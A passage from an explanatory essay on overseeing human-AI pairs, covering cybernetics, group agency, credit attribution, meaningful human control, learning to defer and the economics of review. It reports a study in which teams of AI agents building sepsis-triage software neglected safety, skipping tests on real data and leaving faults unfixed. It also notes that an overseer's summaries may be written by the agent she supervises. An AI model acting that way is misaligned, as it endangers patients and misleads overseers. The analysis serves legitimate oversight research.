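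Time is central to their view because a system has to evaluate what has happened, choose a response and carry it out before events move on. Suppose a coding agent takes a new step every 60 seconds, and its user needs 40 seconds to evaluate each step, 15 to choose a response and 20 to act. She needs 75 seconds in total, so she falls further behind with every step. If a summary cuts her evaluation to 20 seconds, the total drops to 55 and she can keep up. But she keeps control only if the summary is accurate, and the agent she is supervising probably wrote it.

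The approach is less helpful when the goals change. Control means steering towards a goal, so an observer needs to identify the goal to judge whether the pair is in control. If the writer's taste has changed, she and her assistant may still have excellent strategic control over producing the prose she now likes.

### How many responses does a supervisor need?

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave a mathematical answer to part of the problem. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) he defined the variety of a set as the number of distinguishable elements in it. His law of requisite variety limits what any regulator can do. In its simplest form,

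number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

The law assumes that a given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, so no single response puts two different problems right.

Suppose a pair's work can go wrong in 12 ways, and an overseer has three responses: ask for a second reading, correct the report, or switch off the AI. The faults will then lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes, only one of which the hospital wants. At most three of the 12 faults can end well, one for each response. More diligence from the overseer will not raise this limit, because it depends on the number of responses.

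She also has to tell the faults apart. If she can see only whether a report looks fine or odd, she has at most two responses to choose between in practice, and the minimum number of outcomes rises to 12 ÷ 2 = 6. This is a good argument against relying on "approve" and "reject" buttons.

An overseer can improve matters by adding responses or by reducing the number of things that go wrong. If software could independently apply any of four further measures, there would be 3 × 4 = 12 combinations of responses, which might be enough for all 12 faults. Alternatively, restricting what the AI may do might cut the 12 faults to six and the minimum number of outcomes to two. This gives a clearer reason for Bryant's advice to simplify some of the AI's processes, since the supervisor of a simpler AI doesn't need as wide a range of responses.

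The figures can also improve because the pair's standards have slipped and it accepts more outcomes as good enough. The pair will then look better regulated, and the law provides no way to detect the change.

The law can also help identify what an overseer has overlooked. Suppose that four of the 12 faults come from how the radiologist works with the AI, such as skipping unmarked regions, and that no change to the AI's settings fixes them. An overseer who can only adjust the AI cannot fix those four. Ashby and Roger Conant published a related theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). Roughly, they proved that the simplest of the best possible regulators responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, so that its behaviour mirrors the system. They did not prove that a supervisor needs a detailed mental picture of the system, but it follows that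 her response should depend on the state of the pair as well as on the AI's output. For example, a missed bleed calls for a different response if the radiologist was tired than if the AI's marks had drawn her attention elsewhere.

In practice, nobody can list all the ways in which a person and a general-purpose AI might go wrong, and in the simple version of the law, a spelling mistake and a fatal misdiagnosis each count as one fault. This version can therefore show that an overseer has too few responses, but not that she has enough.

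### When consistent members give an inconsistent answer

Neither approach explains when a pair has a judgement of its own. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss this question for committees, courts and companies in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as something that represents the world, has aims, and acts on those aims in light of its representations. Their opening example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright on a table. The robot doesn't need to be conscious to count as an agent, so AI systems and groups can count too.

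A group that acts as one agent needs judgements that are consistent with each other. List and Pettit show that a group's judgements can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Their best-known cases involve three people and majority voting, but the problem also arises in a pair.

Suppose a doctor and an AI both accept that a patient should have an operation if, and only if, there is a bleed and the patient is fit for surgery. The doctor is better at recognising bleeds and the AI is better at predicting fitness, so the hospital lets the doctor decide whether there is a bleed and the AI decide whether the patient is fit. If they agree on whether to operate, the hospital follows their shared view.

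| | Is there a bleed? | Is the patient fit? | Operate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | No | No |
| AI | No | Yes | No |
| The pair | Yes (the doctor decides) | Yes (the AI decides) | No (both agree) |

Each member's answers are consistent and every part of the procedure looked sensible, yet the pair's answers are inconsistent. The pair holds that there is a bleed, that the patient is fit and that nobody should operate.

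The doctor and the AI both advise against the operation, but they agree only because each is relying on its weaker judgement. The doctor's reason is the patient's fitness, which the AI assesses better. The AI's reason is that it detects no bleed, but the doctor is better at detecting bleeds. An overseer who checked only the final recommendations would see that they agree and probably feel reassured. To find the problem, the overseer has to look at their reasons.

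The hospital could accept the two premises and derive the conclusion from them, but it would then operate even though neither member recommended it. Or it could accept the members' shared conclusion without having joint reasons that support it. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can simultaneously accept every consistent combination of individual judgements, treat all members alike, treat all questions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of joint judgements. The hospital's rule treats the members and the questions differently, and it still fails in this case.

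One remedy they discuss is for the group to check each new judgement against those it has already made, and to revise something when they conflict. This suggests a practical test of whether a pair is functioning as one agent, which is whether someone or something notices when its joint judgements conflict and corrects them. The AI could do much of the checking. A pair whose members work together all day can still fail this test, which is a sharper claim than any Bryant makes about coherence.

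A pair could pass the test by being consistent and still be wrong. The theory assumes that each member is consistent, but some AI systems are not, because they may answer the same question differently when someone rephrases it. The theory also starts from the judgements that each member brings to the group, and a doctor who has already seen the AI's assessment of a patient may not have a separate judgement to bring.

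## Who contributed what, and who answers for it?

When a radiologist and an AI working together miss a bleed, or save a patient's life by finding one, people will want to know how much each contributed to the result and who has to answer for it. The two questions can have different answers, since a radiologist may add very little to a report and still have to explain it to the patient's family.

### Comparison by removal

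One way to measure what a member contributes is to take it away and see what changes. A complete comparison needs four versions of the same task: with the person alone, the AI alone, both and neither. Suppose a hospital ran all four on 100 haemorrhages, with these invented results:

| Who reads the scans | Haemorrhages found |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Radiologist alone | 85 |
| AI alone | 90 |
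| Both | 92 |

The 50 in the first row are haemorrhages that the emergency doctors who ordered the scans would have spotted themselves.

Adding the radiologist to the AI leads to 2 more haemorrhages being detected, and adding the AI to the radiologist leads to 7 more. By this measure neither contributes much, yet together they find 42 more than the hospital would find without them. If the pair finds everything that either member would find alone, the measure leaves out 33 haemorrhages that each would have found alone, because removing just one member would not change whether those are found.

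The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, also divides up the 33. A member's Shapley value is the average of what it adds on joining the task, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. The radiologist adds 85 − 50 = 35 if she joins first and 2 if she joins second, so her average is 18.5. The AI adds 40 if it joins first and 7 if it joins second, so its average is 23.5. The two shares sum to 42. Each share equals the number of haemorrhages that only that member would have found, plus half of the 33.

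The same method works for larger groups, such as a radiologist with two AI tools. For *n* members, the share of member *i* is

the sum, over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *v* is what a group achieves and |*S*| is its size. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the method to study language models that reason together, gives the standard case for it. The Shapley value is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes any outcome gets nothing, and shares add up when someone combines two tasks into one.

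Each of these numbers is useful for a different decision. A hospital needs the 2 if it is considering no longer having a radiologist read these scans, the 7 if it is considering cancelling the AI contract, and the 35 if it is planning for an AI outage. The Shapley value is for dividing credit, such as deciding how much of a shared budget each member has earned.

The Shapley value is a poor guide to whether a member should be on the team at all. When the radiologist wrongly rejected some of the AI's correct marks, the pair found only 88 haemorrhages, 2 fewer than the AI alone, but her Shapley value is still (35 − 2) ÷ 2 = 16.5. A hospital that looked only at her share would think she was helping. It would also need far more than 100 haemorrhages to be confident of a gain or loss as small as 2.

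### What removal leaves out

The comparison assumes that the radiologist brings the same effort and skill whether she works alone or with the AI. She may look harder alone because she knows nobody else is looking, or less well because she has lost the habit. Suppose that after a year with the AI she finds 80 haemorrhages alone instead of 85, while the pair still finds 92. Her Shapley value falls to (30 + 2) ÷ 2 = 16 and the AI's rises to (40 + 12) ÷ 2 = 26, because working with the AI has made her worse alone. To avoid crediting the AI for this, the hospital would have to use her solo score from before the AI arrived, or at least report both scores.

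These figures also measure only accuracy at a given goal, finding haemorrhages. They cannot show who decided that small bleeds matter more than quick reports. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, studied who shaped the goals in 638 conversations between people and chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They used a language model to break each goal into small requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch in a day's itinerary, and to trace each requirement to the messages that created or prompted it.

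The AI did 96–99% of the work of carrying out the goals but only 11–26% of the work of shaping them. Its share of the shaping grew as goals became more specific, and in data analysis it eventually introduced more new requirements than the users did. It also influenced requirements that users wrote themselves. In a small sample of these, this most often happened when the user saw something the AI had produced and then thought of a change.

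People seem to be poor judges of who contributed what. When Kim and colleagues showed 10 users an analysis of their own conversations, the users' ratings of contributions moved by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. The study is very small, and it is stronger evidence that the analysis changed their minds than that the analysis was right. The conversations also used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, so the percentages may be out of date.

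A bigger problem for supervision is that the method traces influence only within one conversation. The writer whose taste drifted towards her assistant's smooth style over several months might now ask for a smoother draft, and the method would credit that requirement to her.

### Where does one agent end and another begin?

We can't divide credit among the members without knowing what they are. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find out by experiment. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

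Their simplest example is a mouse on a row of three squares, with cheese usually on the right. If an experimenter changes this so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse will start going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe became wider, so the rock is not an agent, however well it blocks the pipe.

The experimenter changes one feature of the world at a time and records which behaviour adapts. She then cuts the links between things and their consequences to separate the system's goals from its means of reaching them. For example, a mouse seeking cheese normally adjusts to how slippery the floor is. If it stops adjusting once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, its position was only a means. Finally, she attributes decisions that serve the same goal to the same agent.

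Pairs cause trouble at this last step. Kenton and colleagues describe a person and a robot who share a goal, which the robot has to learn by watching the person. Their procedure merges the two into a single agent. They consider this a mistake, which occurs because the case breaks one of the procedure's assumptions, and they hope to correct it.

The procedure merges the two because they have the same goal. A shared goal is only part of what makes a pair, so the merger doesn't show that they form an augmented agent. The procedure would also merge two people who had the same goal but had never met. And it could treat a writer and an assistant trained to win approval as two agents because their goals differ, even if they worked together all day.

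The definition also has a surprising consequence for where the boundary lies. An AI whose behaviour is fixed after training is generally not an agent by this definition, but the AI together with its training process is. Suppose radiologists start skipping regions that an AI tool leaves unmarked. The tool's marks now have a different effect on patients, and a fixed tool will carry on as before until its developer retrains it. The system that can adapt therefore includes the developer, who may never have visited the hospital. (An AI that learns about the change while it works might adapt by itself.)

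Sometimes there is more than one correct way to draw the boundary around an agent. In one common AI design, a component called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another called the actor uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues show that this system can be accurately modelled as two agents or, in less detail, as one. Modelling the critic as the only agent is a mistake, and it hides that the system as a whole is trying to influence the world. An overseer who studied only one member of a pair could likewise miss an aim of the pair as a whole.

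*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) later replaced the yes-or-no test with a score. It measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

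The score can also cover a range of possible goals, which could help someone who suspects that a system is trying to change its users' preferences but doesn't know how. In principle, an overseer could calculate whether the radiologist's goals or the AI's better predict what the pair does. MacDermott and colleagues tested their method only on small problems. Scores would need to be compared carefully, because systems that make more decisions can score higher, and a system that reliably does the opposite of a goal scores as high as one that reliably pursues it.

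Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that whether something is an agent always depends on choices the observer makes, including where to draw the agent's boundary. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of what acts and senses or part of the surroundings.

Their argument fits the results above, though it is philosophical and they leave a formal proof for later. If they are right, an overseer has to decide what she wants to know before she can say where the pair ends. She might draw the line around the radiologist and the AI to find out why small bleeds go unreported, but she would need to include the hospital and the developer to find out who could have prevented it.

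### Tracking and tracing

Causal work can identify what would have changed an outcome, but not who ought to have changed it. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for "meaningful human control" over an automated system. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, restate them as follows:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have been different if those reasons had been different.
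- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

A system could meet both conditions without a person approving each action, and requiring that approval does not guarantee that it meets either.

Reasons can be close to an action or remote from it. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to reasons to brake or change lanes but ignore the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A pair can fail in the same way if the radiologist's AI measures every shadow she asks about but puts the scans in an order that favours quick cases over urgent ones. A hospital could test for this by changing a policy, such as by deciding that missing a small bleed is worse than reporting late. If the pair's reports stay the same, the pair isn't tracking the hospital's reasons.

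Tracing is difficult for a pair because different people hold the relevant knowledge. The radiologist understands scans, the developer understands the AI, and a safety officer may know how many errors reach patients. Perhaps none of them understands how the radiologist's reading has changed since she began working with the AI. If tracing requires someone who understands the whole pair, many hospitals would fail that requirement even though they have assigned a competent doctor to every report.

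A deeper problem with tracking is that the AI may have helped form the reasons it tracks. The writer's assistant now matches her taste very closely, partly because it shaped her taste. The tracking condition requires behaviour and reasons to vary together, which they will do even if the AI shapes the reasons.

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that the reasons that count are normative ones, meaning considerations that favour an action whether or not the person feels moved by them. That would rule out following a preference just because the AI has instilled it. But he also points out that some normative reasons apply equally to everyone, so a system that tracks them is not under any particular person's control.

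Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come from a person's role. A supervisor has reason to make time for her students, and a member of an institution has reason to respect its confidentiality rules. This is a good answer for the radiologist, because her duty to her patients doesn't depend on her tastes. The AI could still change her view of what that duty requires, though. The answer helps the writer much less, because no role settles how her prose should sound.

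### Responsibility without control

When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest person, even if she had little real control over the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Passi and Singh see the same danger for people who use AI agents. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before taking consequential actions. Passi and Singh argue that users often have neither the authority nor the resources to exercise that control. They want the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them to share oversight, with rights to inspect the relevant records after an incident.

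The four-way comparison can reveal a possible crumple zone. In the first example, the radiologist adds 2 haemorrhages to the number the AI finds alone, but she signs every report, including those for the 8 that the pair misses. A hospital that blamed her for all 8 would treat her as if she had much more control than she does. But her small contribution does not excuse her by itself, because she might have added little by not looking at the scans.

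Ye's short position paper *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an AI shapes a judgement and nobody is prepared to take responsibility for it. Ye's main case is peer review. Reviewers can defend an AI's criticism to the paper's authors if they checked it before adopting it, but not if they pasted it in without understanding it, even though the name on the review is the same either way.

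In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who had broken a ban on using AI. They rejected hundreds of submissions linked to reviews that appeared to violate the ban. Ye objects that detecting AI use reveals little about which judgements a reviewer handed over to the AI. Even a full record of who contributed what would not settle who is responsible, because responsibility depends on the duties that come with the work.

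Ye instead proposes checkpoints at the most important judgements, where someone must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and correct mistakes. A radiologist might face one whenever she reports that an unmarked scan is clear. A checkpoint is better than a signature, but people who have surrendered to an AI's answer will endorse it sincerely, and the AI can supply their explanation. It would work better if the person had to explain her reasoning without the AI's help.

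Recording more of the process can also backfire. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists used AI widely but hid it from colleagues for fear of seeming lazy. If people can lose credit because of logs, some will move their work to tools that keep no logs, and an overseer will know less than before.

### A gap or an abundance?

Some philosophers think that AI can leave nobody responsible for a harm, which Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap" in 2004. They argue that people are responsible only for what they could control and foresee, and that nobody can control or foresee everything a learning system does. Pairing people with AI might make such gaps more common. For example, a radiologist could not have predicted which bleed the AI would leave unmarked, and its developer could not have predicted that she would stop looking at unmarked regions.

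Baum and colleagues take the opposite view, that responsibility is abundant. They distinguish being answerable, which means owing others an explanation and justification, from deserving blame. In their view, a role such as surgeon or driver brings a duty to guard against certain harms. If such a harm occurs, the person in that role owes an account of it even if she did nothing wrong. She may answer that the action was justified, or that it was a mistake for which blaming her would be unfair. They call this "strict moral answerability", by analogy with legal offences that require no fault.

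The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to this kind of answerability. He thinks people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that the opportunity came earlier, because a person whose role requires her to guard against a type of harm can take precautions against it even if she cannot foresee the particular case.

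On this view, responsibility is "not a pie". The person who deployed an AI and the company that built it can each be fully answerable for the same harm, and holding one responsible does not make the other less responsible.

The two views are more compatible than they look, because three people could owe the family an explanation for a missed bleed even if nobody deserves blame for it. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't settle who should pay compensation, which the family may care about more. Strict answerability could also create new crumple zones, because the radiologist would have to answer for harms she could not have prevented. She would be protected only if everyone distinguished answering for a harm from being at fault for it, and employers, courts and newspapers often don't.

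### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues connect responsibility with a practical proposal they call anticipatory oversight. A person specifies beforehand the terms on which an agent may act, instead of approving its actions one by one. These terms, the "normative agenda", cover the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle what to do, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to the person. Afterwards the person inspects what the agent did, revises the agenda and starts again.

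In their example, the head of a research group has an AI agent handle her correspondence. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a good reason, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to them. She would not have noticed this by approving the refusals one at a time. When she inspects the whole week, she realises she has a commitment to her students that she never wrote down, and adds it.

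The proposal also helps determine who is responsible when something goes wrong. If the supervisor wrote a careless agenda or never inspected the results, she is responsible. If the agenda was sound but the agent could not follow it, the company that provided the agent is responsible. If nobody can make a system suitable for this kind of oversight, Baum and colleagues think people should not deploy it yet.

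They admit that agendas and inspection records can end up looking like control without providing any. The routine also demands a lot of time and attention from one person. They limit their account to a single person supervising one or more agents, leaving aside supervision by an institution or by several people sharing the job.

Those limits exclude some arrangements that pairs most need, such as a hospital that oversees a radiologist and her AI together. Anticipatory oversight also works best when someone delegates a task and comes back later. A pair exchanges ideas all day, so there is often no clear moment before the AI acts. More seriously, inspection relies on the person's own standards, which may drift as the writer's did. If the head of the group comes to see students as a distraction, she will find nothing to change.

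### When everyone is responsible

Even if several people are each fully answerable for a harm, each may leave the others to prevent it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar in teams consisting only of AI agents.

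In their main experiment, AI agents had to build software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% goal, at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

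A single agent usually chose more safety than a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The difference varied widely between models. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's, but with Sonnet 4.6 the difference was about 1 point.

Srinivasan and colleagues then had a language model read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system on real data and so less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their own part. The researchers calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team these three behaviours could account for:

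| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

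The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. By contrast, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did having them report concerns to the manager or review each other's work. The written specification seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious in their own parts of the system.

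The evidence for the explanation is weaker than that for the remedy. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each team's results, which might have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation. In a second experiment, in which agents built a news recommender, teams again showed signs of diffused responsibility, but this explained the difference in safety much less well. Combining a lead with a specification was the most reliable remedy in both experiments.

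All the models were versions of Claude, and no team had a human member, so the study gives only indirect evidence about human-AI pairs. A pair also has two members instead of nine, and they often look at the same work, whereas each programmer in the study had a separate part. Responsibility could still diffuse in a pair if, for example, the radiologist assumes the AI would have marked any serious bleed, while its developer assumes she will catch whatever it misses.

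Human-in-the-loop practice already names one person responsible, and the study suggests why that may not be enough. The safety lead could inspect the whole system and repair any part of it, but a radiologist with the same title usually can't change how the AI marks or sorts scans. Researchers could test this with real pairs by giving some people only the title and others also the power to inspect and repair the system, then counting how many faults each group fixes.

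Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, count responsibility as diffused when more than one member of a group could have prevented an outcome. For example, if a hospital reports a bleed when either the radiologist or the AI flags it, and both miss one, either could have prevented the error. Naumov and Tao proved that a decision procedure for two members can rule out diffused responsibility only if it is a dictatorship, in which one member can always get the final say.

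Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this differs from their notion because it concerns who could have acted, not who did. A hospital could satisfy the theorem by giving the radiologist the final decision on every report. If she then skims whatever the AI leaves unmarked, she could still prevent every miss, but in practice the AI's marks will determine most reports.

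## Who should decide, and when?

A hospital could split scans between a radiologist and an AI, giving each the final say on some of them, or it could let the AI act and have the radiologist review some of its actions. In continuous tasks such as steering a robot, a controller can also blend the person's and the machine's inputs. Someone has to choose the rule for each arrangement.

### Sending each case to the better judge

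In learning to defer, a model estimates whether the person or the AI is likelier to be right about a case, and routes the case accordingly. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem. Suppose that half of the 100 haemorrhages in the earlier example are in ordinary scans and half are in scans taken after brain surgery, which look unusual. These figures are invented:

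| Haemorrhages found | Ordinary scans (50) | Scans after surgery (50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist decides all | 41 | 44 | 85 |
| AI decides all | 49 | 41 | 90 |
| Each decides one kind | 49 | 44 | 93 |

The AI is better overall, but the hospital finds more haemorrhages by sending the scans taken after surgery to the radiologist.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the basic objective. The system has a classifier, *h*, which answers cases, and a rejector, *r*, which is 0 if the AI keeps the case and 1 if the person gets it. For a case *x* with right answer *y*, where the person would answer *m*, the system should minimise the average of

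(1 − *r*(*x*)) × [*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *r*(*x*) × [*m* ≠ *y*].

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, so mistakes count only when made by whoever decides the case. The best possible rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right about the case. If asking the person carries a penalty, their chance of being right must exceed the AI's by at least that penalty.

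The number of mistakes changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more possible answer and train the system on a smoother measure. They prove that minimising this measure leads to the same best rule as minimising mistakes, if the model is flexible enough.

They also train both parts together, so that the AI can concentrate on cases the person finds hard. In one example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple classifier that has to handle both groups does badly on both, but it can learn the smaller group well if it leaves the larger one to the expert. But such an AI may be nearly useless on the cases it normally defers, so it can't cover for the expert or check her work there.

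Deferral also removes the person from every case the AI keeps. In the table, the AI misses one haemorrhage in the ordinary scans, and no person checks those scans.

### When the expert gets tired

The basic method assumes that a person is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

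Mou and colleagues built a deferral system that takes account of the time and whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the system scored 0.84 at separating images with a finding from images without it, compared with 0.79 for ordinary deferral. They had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a hospital would probably be smaller. When they replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled everyday images, accuracy improved by 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

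Routing cases to a person can itself tire them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts whose workload grows with every case they receive. One expert starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100% and then declines towards 70%. The system has to plan ahead, because an easy case sent now may leave the expert too tired for a hard one later. Zhang and colleagues set a minimum workload as well as a maximum, so that the system can't bypass the person altogether. They assume that fatigue disappears between sessions.

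Other papers relax more of the original assumptions. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* covers choosing among several experts, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows the experts' skill and availability to change. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), the system learns what each agent is good at while assigning tasks, and keeps each agent's long-run workload within a limit.

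### Blending two inputs

In shared control, the person and the machine both act at the same time, and a controller combines their inputs:

action = *a* × human input + (1 − *a*) × machine input.

The person has full control when *a* is 1, and the machine has full control when it is 0. Suppose someone uses a joystick to move a robot arm 10 centimetres to the left, while the machine would move it 2 centimetres. With *a* = 0.5, the arm moves 6 centimetres.

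*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of setting *a* while the user steered a robot arm. In all three, the robot took over whenever the user let go of the controls. Fourteen people did the simulated tasks, such as putting cups on plates, and 13 did the tasks on a real robot.

| Method | *a* while the user steers | Success in simulation | Success on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
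| Robot alone | No user | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| User alone | 1 | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Takeover | 1 | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Equal blend | 0.5 | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Agreement-based | Higher when the two disagree | 75.0% | 67.2% |

The agreement-based method compares the directions of the two inputs. If they match, *a* is close to 0, and the user loses little because the robot is already going the right way. If they are at right angles, *a* is 0.5, and if they are opposed, it is close to 1. The equal blend did no better than the user alone in simulation, probably because one task required the user to keep pushing against the robot, so the two inputs largely cancelled out. The robot nearly always failed by itself, so the study shows that people can compensate for a poor robot but is weaker evidence about how to share control with a good one.

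Other designs set *a* according to confidence. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), the person's share falls as the robot's confidence about what the person is trying to do increases. *BlenDAgger* (2026) raises the person's share when the two inputs diverge, when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation or when the person pushes hard. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps the machine's share at 0.8 while the person is steering, so the person always has some influence.

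Trautman (2015) points out in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* that blending has a basic flaw, because the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. If a wheelchair user steers left around a pillar and the machine steers right, an equal blend goes straight into the pillar. Many decisions that a person and a machine make together, such as whether to operate on a patient, have no sensible average.

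### What is a review worth?

For separate actions, such as sending a message or issuing a report, the AI often proposes an action and a person reviews it. A simple calculation shows when the review is worthwhile.

Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong. If it is wrong, the reviewer corrects it with probability *d* and avoids a loss of *L*, so the expected benefit is *p* × *d* × *L*. The action is right with probability 1 − *p*. In that case the reviewer overturns it with probability *f*, which causes a loss of *M*, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*. If the review costs *c*, it is worth doing when

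*p·d·L* − (1 − *p*)*·f·M* > *c*.

Suppose 2% of actions are wrong, the reviewer corrects 80% of those, and each correction avoids a loss of 10,000. She also overturns 1% of the correct actions, at a loss of 2,000 each, and a review costs 20. The benefit per action is 0.02 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 160 and the harm is 0.98 × 0.01 × 2,000 = 19.6. Review is therefore worth about 140 per action, or about 120 after subtracting its cost.

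If the reviewer corrects only 5% of the wrong actions, the benefit falls to 10. The harm is still 19.6, so review makes things worse even if it is free. With the other numbers unchanged, the reviewer has to correct about 20% of the wrong actions for review to break even.

People don't always reach that level. In Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot rejected about 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones. A reviewer with those rates would produce a benefit of about 40 per action and a harm of about 137, a net loss of about 97 before counting her time. Those participants were solving puzzles, and nobody had trained them to review anything, so a professional should do better. But an organisation that has never measured *d* and *f* doesn't know whether its reviewers help.

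The rule also shows which actions to review. With the original reviewer, review is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above about 0.5%. Actions below that threshold can go ahead without her.

### How much can one person review?

Suppose an AI takes 300 actions an hour, about six of them wrong, and each review takes 30 seconds. One person working without a break can review at most 120 actions an hour, or 40% of them.

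If she picks 120 actions at random, she will see 2.4 of the errors on average and correct about 1.9. Checking all 300 would leave her 12 seconds for each, and if *d* fell to 0.3 as a result, she would correct 1.8 errors and have more chances to overturn a correct action. But if software can rank the actions by risk well enough to put five of the six errors among her 120, she will correct four. Choosing which actions she sees can therefore help much more than asking her to work faster.

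A review can also delay the cases queued behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions and can pass them to a queue of experts. The best policy is to defer only if the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes later. In the example above, the review is worth only 140, so if it would cause delay costing 150, the action should go ahead unreviewed. In the paper's tests on medical exam questions, taking account of the queue made a large difference when the experts fell behind, but none when they kept up.

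Their model assumes that the experts are always right, but it treats feedback more realistically, since the system can check whether the AI was right only when an expert reviews the answer. If a few early reviews of some kind of answer happen to go well, a naive system may stop sending that kind to the experts and never correct its overestimate of the AI's accuracy. Saketos and colleagues therefore start the system with a pessimistic estimate, so that it requests more reviews at first. Mou and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which a system that rarely defers to a tired expert can't detect when she has recovered.

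The ranking can hide errors. Saketos and colleagues suggest measuring confidence by how often the AI gives the same answer across repeated attempts at a question. An AI that makes the same mistake every time will get a high confidence score, which puts the mistake at the bottom of the reviewer's list. She would find such mistakes only if she also reviewed a random sample of the actions that the software rates as safe.

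### Checkpoints before irreversible steps

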